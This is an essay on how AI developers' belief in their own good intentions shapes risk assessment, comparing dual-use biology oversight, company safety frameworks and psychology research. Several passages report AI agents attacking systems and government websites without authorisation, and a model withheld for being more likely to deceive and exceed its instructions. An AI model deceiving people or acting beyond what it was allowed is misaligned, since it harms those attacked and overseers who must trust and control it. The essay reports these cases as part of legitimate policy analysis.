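# How developers' beliefs about their own benevolence shape risk assessment in frontier AI

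## Dual use, risk assessment and developers' beliefs about themselves

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their founders said early on that they wanted advanced AI to be safe and to benefit everyone, and several of their leaders have argued that a dangerous technology is better in their hands than in someone else's. People who are sure they mean well might see the dangers of their own work more clearly than others would, or less clearly, or the belief might make little difference.

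A developer can have good intentions and still assess risk badly. A risk assessment is a set of claims about what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether the benefits are worth it, and a sincere person can get every one of them wrong. An insurance company that wants to make money may estimate the chance of a house fire very well, because it loses money when its estimates are wrong. Intentions do affect risk directly in one way, since a developer that means harm is itself a hazard. But good intentions are little help in predicting accidents, theft, or what other people will do with the results.

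Since the early 2000s, governments, funders and social scientists have asked whether researchers who study disease to prevent it can tell when their findings would help someone spread it. The answers are a useful comparison for AI, where the record is much shorter.

### Dual use and the mousepox experiment

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The standard example is a study of mousepox, a disease of mice related to smallpox, that Australian scientists published in 2001. The work had a possible use in controlling plagues of mice, but the modified virus was far deadlier than the scientists expected. It killed all of the unprotected mice, all of the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of the mice with genetic resistance, as Evans recounts in *Dual-use decision making* (2015). The scientists had not set out to defeat a vaccine, but their result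 raised the worry that someone might use it to make a related human disease more lethal.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the scientists had told their reviewers beforehand that the experiment might produce a virus lethal to the mice, but had called this unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted the disease. Two committees read the proposal, one at the scientists' research organisation and one advising the Australian government. Ron Jackson, one of the scientists, recalled that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. Before publication, the team consulted colleagues and two recognised smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the results, and the government did not object.

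The scientists did not necessarily estimate badly, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The committees' role is more revealing. If Jackson's recollection is right, they considered whether the virus could escape the laboratory, but nobody raised what a reader might do with the paper. They could have overlooked that question without any bad motive.

### How the United States came to define "research of concern"

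The mousepox paper and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists later in 2001 made the misuse of biology a policy question. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council found that no national or international body was responsible for judging, before an experiment took place, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full.

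The committee mostly wanted to extend existing procedures. Researchers would state on a form they already filled in whether they judged their project to fall into one of the seven kinds. Their institution's biosafety committee would then examine the project and pass hard cases upwards. For publication, the committee preferred self-governance, meaning rules that a profession or company writes, applies and can change itself.

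The committee also proposed an expert board, and in 2004 the government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Because someone could misuse almost any finding in biology, in 2007 the board separated dual-use research in general from a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). This was life science work whose results others could directly misapply to pose a serious threat, for instance to public health or agriculture (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). Under the board's scheme, a project's lead scientist first decided whether it was DURC, and the institution assessed the risk only if the scientist decided it was. A government-wide policy on DURC followed in 2012, during a dispute over research on H5N1 influenza. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research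 of Concern* that the idea of dual use had failed to clearly identify which research might need extra scrutiny.

In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that replaces the DURC rules, ends federal funding for the riskiest experiments and provides for an independent review body, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. Lead scientists must still continuously evaluate their own work for signs that it falls into a restricted class, as the University of Minnesota's news service, CIDRAP, reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Much of the research on biologists' attitudes dates from the DURC years and uses that term.

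Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, observed that policy discussions of dual use typically present a well-meaning researcher who must protect the work from malevolent outsiders. They argued that this exaggerates and misplaces the threat because it overlooks how much laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by practice, and which a terrorist could not get from a journal. A flattering picture of researchers can therefore accompany too much fear of some hazards as well as too little of others. It also tends to leave out the researcher as a possible hazard, which is a larger omission in AI. Outsiders may misuse a model, but a model may also act against its developer's wishes, and a company might use a very capable model to gain power for itself.

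### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

When the head of a laboratory says "we are the good ones", the remark may express any of four beliefs.

The claim "My aims are good" is about what the speaker is trying to achieve. Of the four claims, it is the one a person has the best evidence for, though an organisation's aims are harder to determine than a person's and may shift as its staff and investors change.

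Someone who says "my character is good" is also predicting that they will act on their good aims when doing so is against their interests, for example by reporting an embarrassing test result or delaying a product that a competitor is about to match. Someone who is sure of their aims may still doubt their character, which is a good reason to ask for outside checks.

To judge whether it is better than its rivals, a developer needs to know about them as well as itself. Even a careless developer can be right that it is better, if its rivals are more careless. If three companies each believe they are the most careful of the three, at least two are mistaken.

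"My work will do great good" is a forecast about the technology. A cynic could make the same forecast, so believing it isn't evidence of good motives. But the belief appeals to people who have given their careers to the work, and it is easily mistaken for such evidence, so that doubting the benefits can seem like doubting the people's motives.

Here, developers' belief in their own benevolence means the belief that their aims and character are good, and often that they compare well with their rivals. Developers who believe this usually also predict that their work will do great good, but that prediction needs separate evidence.

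### The steps of risk assessment

Risk assessment starts with hazard identification, which means noticing what could go wrong at all. The assessor then estimates how likely each hazard is and how severe the harm would be, weighs the total against the expected benefits, and decides whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, or stop. Writers on dual use commonly treat risk as probability multiplied by harm, and Evans takes that account as a starting point. It gives a simple rule: go ahead if the expected benefit exceeds the sum of probability times harm over the hazards listed. In symbols, with B for the expected benefit, p for the probability of each hazard and h for the size of its harm, the rule is to go ahead if

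B > p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 100 units, and its assessors list two hazards: an accident, with a probability of 1 per cent and a harm of 2,000 units, and a theft, with a probability of 0.2 per cent and a harm of 20,000. The expected harm is 20 units from the accident and 40 from the theft. The total of 60 is less than the expected benefit, so the project goes ahead.

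A developer's beliefs about itself can enter this calculation at five places.

**The list of hazards.** A further hazard with a probability of 0.1 per cent and a harm of 50,000 would add 50 to the expected harm, bringing the total to 110 and stopping the project. If nobody lists that hazard, the total stays at 60, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is missing. The hazards most likely to be left out are those that come from the developer itself, whose leaders might abuse what they have built or whose standards might slip under pressure. People confident of their own aims and character may not think of these hazards, or they may search harder than others because they see searching as part of being responsible.

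Harm usually occurs only when a fault arises and the developer fails to catch it. A team that trusts itself will give a low estimate of the chance that it fails, and it may be right. But if the true probability of theft were 0.5 per cent instead of 0.2, the risk of theft alone would cancel the whole benefit. Data could correct such an error, but they are scarce in this field. Rappert points out that assessors of dual-use research have to estimate the chance that unspecified people will use a finding for an unspecified weapon at an unspecified time. With so little evidence, their estimates depend heavily on what they already believe.

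**The benefits.** If the expected benefit is really 50, the original project fails the test even with its short list of hazards. The belief that the work will do great good directly affects this estimate. Rappert found that participants in dual-use debates typically assume the benefits of research but expect anyone who sees a risk to substantiate it. Evans adds that people tend to give too much weight to goods that are close to them and personally meaningful, such as a scientist's enjoyment of research, compared with later effects on strangers.

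The simple rule compares going ahead with nothing happening, but developers often compare it with a rival doing the work instead. This is the counterfactual argument that someone will build the system anyway, so it is better that we do. The project with all three hazards has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 110, a net loss of 10. If a more careless rival would otherwise produce the same benefit with an expected harm of 150, a net loss of 50, then going ahead looks 40 units better than standing aside, and a project that failed the simple rule now passes. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the rival being more dangerous and on the developer's entry displacing the rival's work. If both build the system, the world bears both sets of risks. The figure of 150 comes from the developer's belief that it is better than its rivals, which usually rests on thin evidence because companies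 see little of one another's internal work.

The formula has no term for who decides, yet whoever decides also fills in its terms. Evans argues that leaving such decisions to scientists, or to any other single group, is likely to skew them. Rappert describes a University of Maryland proposal for independent peer review of dangerous research, made partly because researchers who judge their own work have a conflict of interest. A developer confident of its own good character will see less need for independent review. *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (National Research Council, 2009) suggests that life scientists favour oversight that their own community designs and runs.

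In AI, a company makes many of these choices in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Typically the company names some dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and describes a threshold for each. It tests its models as it develops them, and if a model reaches a threshold, it commits to stronger safeguards before training the model further or releasing it. So the company chooses the hazards and the tests, and in most cases its own leadership decides whether a model has passed. This resembles the biologists' self-governance, except that the company also sells the product.

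There are three main views of how developers' belief in their own benevolence affects risk assessment. The first is that it is protective, because people who care about the outcome look for dangers, spend money on safety and hold back when others would not. The second is that it distorts judgment, because people who are sure of their own goodness stop checking themselves and see little reason for anyone else to check them. The third is that it matters less than incentives, and that companies under the same commercial pressure will behave in much the same way whatever their leaders believe. These views differ in ways that can be tested. If the belief is protective, the developers who hold it most strongly should notice more hazards in their own work, discount their own hopes for its benefits, and accept outside reviewers with the power to stop them. If it distorts judgment, they should be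 alert to misuse by outsiders but slow to see dangers they create themselves, and the rules they write should make little allowance for their being wrong about their own character. If incentives matter more, beliefs should predict little about developers' behavior after accounting for competition, and a developer's caution should change with the pressure on it even when its opinion of itself does not.

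## The view that well-meaning developers make AI safer

OpenAI and Anthropic both started from the belief that someone would build very powerful AI whether or not they did, and that the world would be safer if careful people were among the builders. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal effectively with the technology's impact on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help, which would require OpenAI to judge its rivals' values.

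The fullest recent statement of the view comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls wondering whether to work on AI. Part of his answer was that AI's dangers depend on what its builders and their governments do, so the odds are not fixed.

### The argument for building it

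The argument starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular developer takes part. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes Anthropic's course as a middle way between staying out, which would deny people the benefits of AI or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

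Someone can hold this view and still want everybody to slow down. Amodei argues against a careful company leaving the field while others carry on, but in September 2026 he called for a slower pace. AI had begun to speed up AI research, he said, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called for a slowdown and warned that companies lack adequate safeguards for their most capable systems, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

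For this view to hold, a developer's conduct must also make a large difference to the risk. Amodei gives two examples. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

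Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regards the view that well-meaning developers make AI safer as the assumption Anthropic cannot do without. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If Mowshowitz is right, a careful company reduces the risk less than it thinks while still helping to bring the dangerous technology closer.

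On this view, developers who care more about risk can also be expected to look harder for hazards and spend more to reduce them. Amodei gives an example in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic tested how far its models could help people with dangerous biology, found the results concerning, and put strong safeguards on the models at a commercial cost. A company that did not care might never have run the tests, and without the results it would have had no reason to bear that cost.

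So far, the argument justifies only modest hope, since one careful company controls only its own models. Amodei makes the larger claim that good practice spreads between companies, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Competition for staff also spreads good practice. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

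This account comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and outsiders cannot easily count the cases. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they expect the company to like hearing it. Still, the account plausibly explains how one company could reduce risk at others.

In this account, good motives also matter little once the race has started. A rival that copies a safety practice to stop losing engineers need not care about safety. Only the first company has to be well-meaning, because the rest respond to incentives. Anyone who accepts Amodei's mechanism is therefore partway to the view that incentives matter more than beliefs, though the two views differ on why the first company acted.

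The last step is that the careful developer should be at the frontier, and preferably leading it. Amodei says that a leader has more power to raise other companies' standards, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. It is less clear how much Anthropic needs to lead. Calvin criticised the company for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that it could have handled this better. According to a footnote in the November essay, the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt the trade-off, because if a company in second place can also raise standards, the extra influence of first place has to justify the extra speed.

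### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Some people who are far more pessimistic than Amodei about the risks still accept the conclusion. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and led a team there studying what advanced AI might do to the world. Carlsmith left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and explained the decision a few days later in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

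The essay treats the company and the job separately. Carlsmith judges that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, arguing that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, showing others how to test for it and supporting suitable regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Carlsmith weighs these benefits against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race, bringing powerful AI sooner and deploying it in risky ways. Carlsmith feels worse about the industry without Anthropic than with it, but admits to being less sure of this than one would like. Carlsmith also argues that one person's work could be worth doing even at a company that was harmful overall.

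But Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing such a catastrophe or playing an important part in it. Carlsmith thinks no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the best available plan is either to be lucky or to get less capable AIs to solve the problem quickly, under commercial and political pressure, when those AIs might be working against the people relying on them. Carlsmith also says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

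Carlsmith and Amodei disagree about what could justify continuing. Amodei counts AI's benefits among the reasons to build it. Carlsmith thinks the benefits are serious but do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may develop it anyway. On that view, Anthropic's reason for building it would disappear if governments and companies found a way to ensure that nobody built superintelligence until people understood how to do so safely. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even without such an agreement, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

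Carlsmith is nearly as wary of the job's effects, because a company can be an echo chamber, and a salary and shares can make an employee slower to push for things that hurt the business. Carlsmith had already set out many core views in public, agreed with Anthropic on freedom to write about most subjects without its approval, and planned to stay in a financial position where leaving would be comfortable. These precautions suggest that Carlsmith is confident in their own aims but less confident that those aims will survive working there.

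The essay is some evidence for the protective view, because Carlsmith joined in order to do good and still listed the dangers of his new employer in detail. But he wrote it before starting work, so it is better evidence about the kind of person the mission attracts than about how well such a person keeps noticing hazards after joining.

### An appeal to responsibility in the life sciences

Jo Husbands, who worked for many years on dual-use issues at the US National Academies, makes a related argument that biologists engage more readily with the possible misuse of their work when it is presented as part of responsible science than as a security requirement. Scientists already see themselves as doing research properly and for the public good, and an appeal to responsibility builds on that.

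Requirements are better at making scientists answer set questions than at making them think of new ones, so scientists' own sense of responsibility has practical value. The American rules on research of concern left the first decision to a project's lead scientist. One who thought of the rules as paperwork could tick "no" in good faith and stop thinking, while one who felt responsible for the consequences might notice a danger that wasn't on any list.

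Developers who are willing to look for risks may still fail to find them. The mousepox team acted responsibly by consulting smallpox experts before publishing, and the experts saw no reason to withhold the results.

Husbands's argument also depends on weaker assumptions than the AI companies' argument. It requires only that scientists want to do the right thing and respond when someone appeals to that wish. They do not have to be better than other scientists, and nobody has to conclude that a dangerous experiment is best done in their own laboratory. An AI company that says it should be at the frontier because it is careful is implying that it is more careful than its competitors, a claim that favours its own growth.

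### What developers have given up

The companies' defenders point to occasions when good intentions cost money. Such an act is evidence of good motives only so far as a company without them would have acted differently. In terms of probability, an observer should multiply the odds that a company is well-meaning by this ratio:

P(act | well-meaning company) ÷ P(act | company that cares only about profit)

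Suppose a well-meaning company would withhold a flawed model nine times out of ten, and a purely commercial one would do so six times out of ten because flawed products annoy customers. An observer who began with even odds and then saw a company withhold a flawed model should put the chance that the company is well-meaning at 60 per cent. If the commercial company would withhold the model only one time in ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent. So a large sacrifice may be weak evidence of motive if self-interest would have led to the same choice.

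**OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra.** On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

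OpenAI lost some weeks of sales and some reputation when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept most of its investment. It had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson found users promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the underlying model, said it would build later versions on it, and released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

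The decision is good evidence that a bad result on a safety test could stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company that cared only about its business might well have made the same choice. A model that deceives people and acts without permission is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was also under pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

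Some people suspect that such announcements are cynical, and that a company calls its model dangerous to make it sound powerful. Jackson replies that many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so the publicity was not obviously worth having. That seems right but incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on the same day that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than the company's previous models. OpenAI clearly had a bar, but it is harder to say how high it was.

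**Anthropic's delayed training run.** On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (essay quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

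Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. The most obvious commercial reason for OpenAI's decision doesn't apply to Anthropic, which had no particular faulty model to explain away, so the delay is somewhat better evidence of a wish to be careful.

The delay has other possible explanations. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public. Amodei was also campaigning for laws to slow the whole industry, and a voluntary delay makes such a campaign more convincing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the announcement came eleven days after the company had gone public and raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait. Outsiders also have little way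 of checking when the training run would otherwise have started, though evaluators placed inside the company might eventually help.

Amodei's reply to Calvin lists other acts from the previous year that were good for safety and bad for business. They include support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular; the delay of a model called Mythos; a dispute with the Pentagon; and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei argues that these far outweigh Calvin's complaints, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei regards those two as ordinary business.

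Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot through the acts on Amodei's list and does not think any of them was a scheme, but he believes that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act in ways the public could not see. Comparing the lengths of the two lists will not settle the matter, because a company that wanted both to be safe and to win would produce both.

Ivan Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, offers a less flattering explanation that also fits the sacrifices. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Vendrov argues that the organisation seeks power within the limit of being seen as good, including by its own staff. On this account, the sacrifices are sincere and substantial, and many of the individuals are trying to do good, but the company stops giving things up once it has done enough to think well of itself. This predicts generous acts when people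 are watching and the choice looks moral, but much less restraint in decisions that look like routine business, such as how much computing power to buy. Calvin's list fits that pattern, though it also fits Amodei's explanation that a company has to be at the frontier to influence it.

AI companies at least have more at stake now than they did in the early days. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), an essay on David Bau's website by an admirer of Anthropic, notes that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019. The essay says this felt like theatre because OpenAI had nothing to lose. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving up things that customers and investors wanted.

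### Whether developers can judge their own trustworthiness

Even if all these acts were sincere, they would show only that a developer cares about safety. The argument also depends on developers being able to tell that they are more trustworthy than whoever would take their place. Most of its other premises apply equally to every developer. If powerful AI is coming and careful builders make it safer, then any company that believes itself careful has a reason to enter the race, even if it is wrong about itself. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which had also set out to be the responsible developer. Vendrov imagines them deciding that Altman could not be trusted and that nobody else could do what was needed. Whether or not they thought this, they started another company at the frontier.

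Developers have some evidence for comparing themselves with their rivals. They can read one another's published safety tests and see who supports which laws, and people who have worked at two companies can compare them. Carlsmith prefers Anthropic to some of its competitors partly because of its attitude to safety. But these comparisons are imprecise, and a developer knows the reasons for its own decisions while seeing mostly its rivals' mistakes.

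Introspection gives developers only limited evidence about their own motives. In a discussion under Carlsmith's essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant reported pushing inside Anthropic for things that would cost the company money, and hardly ever noticing any thought of personal loss. Another replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The first participant accepted that outsiders should find this risk plausible, but still felt justified in their own confidence. Both could be right. A person may be unmoved by money and still be unable to prove it to anyone else, since someone influenced by money might say the same thing.

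Mowshowitz thinks the best available developer can still fall short of what is needed. Vendrov suggests that Anthropic's working standard is to look no worse than Altman, which a company could meet without being safe. The argument supports such a developer's presence only if the developer displaces a worse one or improves the others enough to outweigh speeding them up.

The companies' best reply is that they are not asking for blind trust. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the law to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If outsiders had those powers, it would matter less whether a developer was right about itself. Jackson, who praised OpenAI for shelving its model, wants governments to make such decisions for the same reason. Until they do, developers make them, so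 although Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, Anthropic itself would judge whether that point had been reached.

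## The view that believing in one's own goodness distorts judgment

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who would have to keep it. Some critics think their belief in their own goodness makes that judgment worse.

Critics argue that developers can misjudge risk without lying about it, because sincere people can treat their good motives as evidence about their work. Since they mean well, the project seems safer, a shortcut more excusable and an outside inspector less necessary. A sincere executive may therefore understand the company's risks less well than one who only pretends to care about safety. Treating good motives as evidence in this way is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people lean, usually without noticing, towards a conclusion they want to reach. Developers have both money and self-respect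 as reasons to want to conclude that their work is good, and on this view self-respect would bias their judgment even if they had no money at stake.

Most of the research behind this view concerns charity workers and members of the public. It can show that such distortions happen, but not how large they are at an AI company.

### The halo effect in charities

Charities resemble the more idealistic AI companies in that many people work there because they believe in the cause. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, began studying them after advising the United Nations and various charities on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. She recalls in *The NGO Halo effect* that these organisations typically had rules and programmes an auditor could check, but the rules did not always prevent abuse or bring it to light. She wondered whether people who thought of their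 organisation as good also assumed that everyone in it would behave well.

The term "NGO halo effect" refers to the tendency of people in non-governmental organisations to excuse or overlook wrongs because they idealise the organisation's mission, morals or people. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2024) sets out three ways this can happen. In moral justification, people see the mission as important enough to excuse bad means. In moral superiority, they put the organisation's morals above the law or social norms. In moral naivety, they believe their colleagues are good people, so they put little effort into rules and supervision, and misconduct goes unpunished.

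*How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs* (de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 34 staff and volunteers from charities around the world to look for these patterns. The interviews yielded 151 cases of unethical behaviour. Corrupt hiring, such as favouritism and nepotism, was the most common kind and came up in 47 per cent of the interviews. The researchers linked 139 of the cases (92 per cent) to the halo effect. They attributed 45 per cent of all cases to moral naivety, 25 per cent to moral superiority and 22 per cent to moral justification. Some people had given donors false data about the charity's work, and others had failed to follow up misconduct because they put the mission first. Some interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels".

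Every case in the collection involved wrongdoing, so the researchers could not compare the 92 per cent figure with a rate for good conduct. If they had also collected 151 cases of charity workers behaving well, and the workers had admired the mission and trusted one another in 92 per cent of those too, the halo would be an ordinary part of working for a charity and would not help predict misconduct. The categories are also broad. A manager who gives an offender a second chance may be morally naive, but managers in companies with no noble mission do the same. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues accept that their sample was small and that they cannot say the halo was the sole or main cause of any of the cases.

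De Bruin Cardoso then turned to surveys, which can compare people who idealise their organisation more with people who idealise it less. In 2023 she surveyed 256 charity employees. According to Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities’ moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour*, they strongly believed that their cause was sacred or extraordinarily important, and that any means necessary to achieve the mission were acceptable. Her thesis also includes two studies, with a total of 804 participants, in which stronger idealisation was associated with more unethical behaviour. She calls the relationship moderate in the thesis abstract, in ERIM's *PhD Defence Isabel de Bruin Cardoso*. De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, report the association for all three kinds of idealisation: of the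 mission, of the organisation's morals and of its people.

This is better evidence than the interviews, because the researchers did not start from known cases of wrongdoing. But an association does not establish which came first. People who have bent the rules for a charity may praise its mission afterwards to feel better about what they did. Poor management could also cause both blind trust and misconduct.

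The findings carry over to AI companies only in part. De Bruin Cardoso traces the halo to three features of charities: they may not pay out profits to owners, they choose their own mission, and people take part voluntarily. Frontier AI companies also choose their own missions and attract believers, but they can make their owners and staff very rich. Hiring a relative is also a different kind of failure from underestimating the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Moral naivety comes closest to a failure of risk assessment, since people who trust their colleagues are likely to overlook the risks those colleagues pose. A company might guard its models carefully against foreign spies but give much less thought to an employee who could steal them or an executive who could misuse them.

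### Moral licensing

Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when a good deed seems to make a later lapse more acceptable, as when someone volunteers all day and then litters on the way home. People at an AI company that has paid for one expensive safeguard might similarly feel entitled to relax about another.

Monin and Miller published some of the first experiments on the effect in 2001. In one, participants chose the best of five job applicants. For some participants the outstanding applicant was a white woman or a black man, and for others all five were white men. Participants who could choose the woman or the black man were later more willing to say that a different job suited men or white people better. Having shown that they were not prejudiced, they seemed to feel freer to express a preference that might look prejudiced.

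Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated this experiment online with 932 Americans. A panel of reviewers approved the methods before data collection began. The effect was close to zero in the scenario about race. In the scenario about gender it was reversed, and participants who had been able to choose a woman showed less preference for men afterwards. Psychologists use the term "moral consistency" for this pattern, in which people who have done one good thing go on to do another.

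A single failed replication would not settle much, but the wider literature also gives reason to doubt the effect. The first meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, estimated it at 0.31 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 means, roughly, that the average person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than 58 per cent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 per cent expected with no effect. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which inflates pooled estimates. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways and got estimates of 0.18 and −0.05. They thought the higher figure might still be too high and the lower one too low.

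In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an overall effect of 0.21. The effect averaged 0.26 in published experiments but only 0.02 in unpublished ones, which is a strong sign of publication bias. After correction for this bias, the overall estimate fell slightly below zero.

They also sorted the experiments by whether anyone was watching. The corrected effect was −0.01 when participants acted unobserved and 0.51 when they knew that someone would see their choices. An effect of 0.51 means that the average person who had done a good deed would behave worse than about 70 per cent of the comparison group. This second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and the plausible range runs from zero to 0.79. The observed and unobserved experiments may also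 have differed in other ways.

If the difference is real, it counts against the claim that self-belief distorts judgment, because people who feel licensed by their good opinion of themselves should lapse in private as well as in public. Rotella and colleagues think reputation is a better explanation, because people who have shown others that they are good can then behave slightly less well without damaging their reputation. They call the evidence about self-image inconclusive because the original experimenters had not set out to test it.

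AI companies have an audience, so the reputational kind of moral licensing could apply to them. It would fit Vendrov's suspicion that Anthropic makes sacrifices until it looks good enough and then stops. But the experiments mostly involved individuals making two small choices in a row, which is weak evidence about a company that delays one model and hurries another. Licensing is the weakest of the psychological arguments for the distortion view. Anyone who relies on it also has to explain why one good deed should not make the next more likely.

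### Liking a technology and judging its risks

The more people like a technology, the more useful and safe they tend to think it is. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* reviews surveys in which respondents rated nuclear power and motorcycles as very risky and low in benefits, and antibiotics and vaccinations as beneficial and low in risk.

Such ratings may be right, since antibiotics, for example, really are useful and fairly safe. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, therefore tested whether feelings also influenced the ratings. They gave people information meant to make a technology seem better or worse overall, and judgments of both its risks and its benefits shifted. Someone who had read only about the benefits of nuclear power, for example, would tend to lower their estimate of its risks despite learning nothing new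 about them. In a second experiment, participants had to answer quickly, and the link between high benefit and low risk grew stronger, as one would expect if people fall back on a general feeling when they have no time to think. They named this shortcut the affect heuristic.

The result has replicated better than moral licensing. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between risk and benefit judgments across three technologies. They did not replicate the finding that people change their view of a technology's risks after reading that it has few benefits. That exception matters little for AI developers, who hear a great deal about large benefits.

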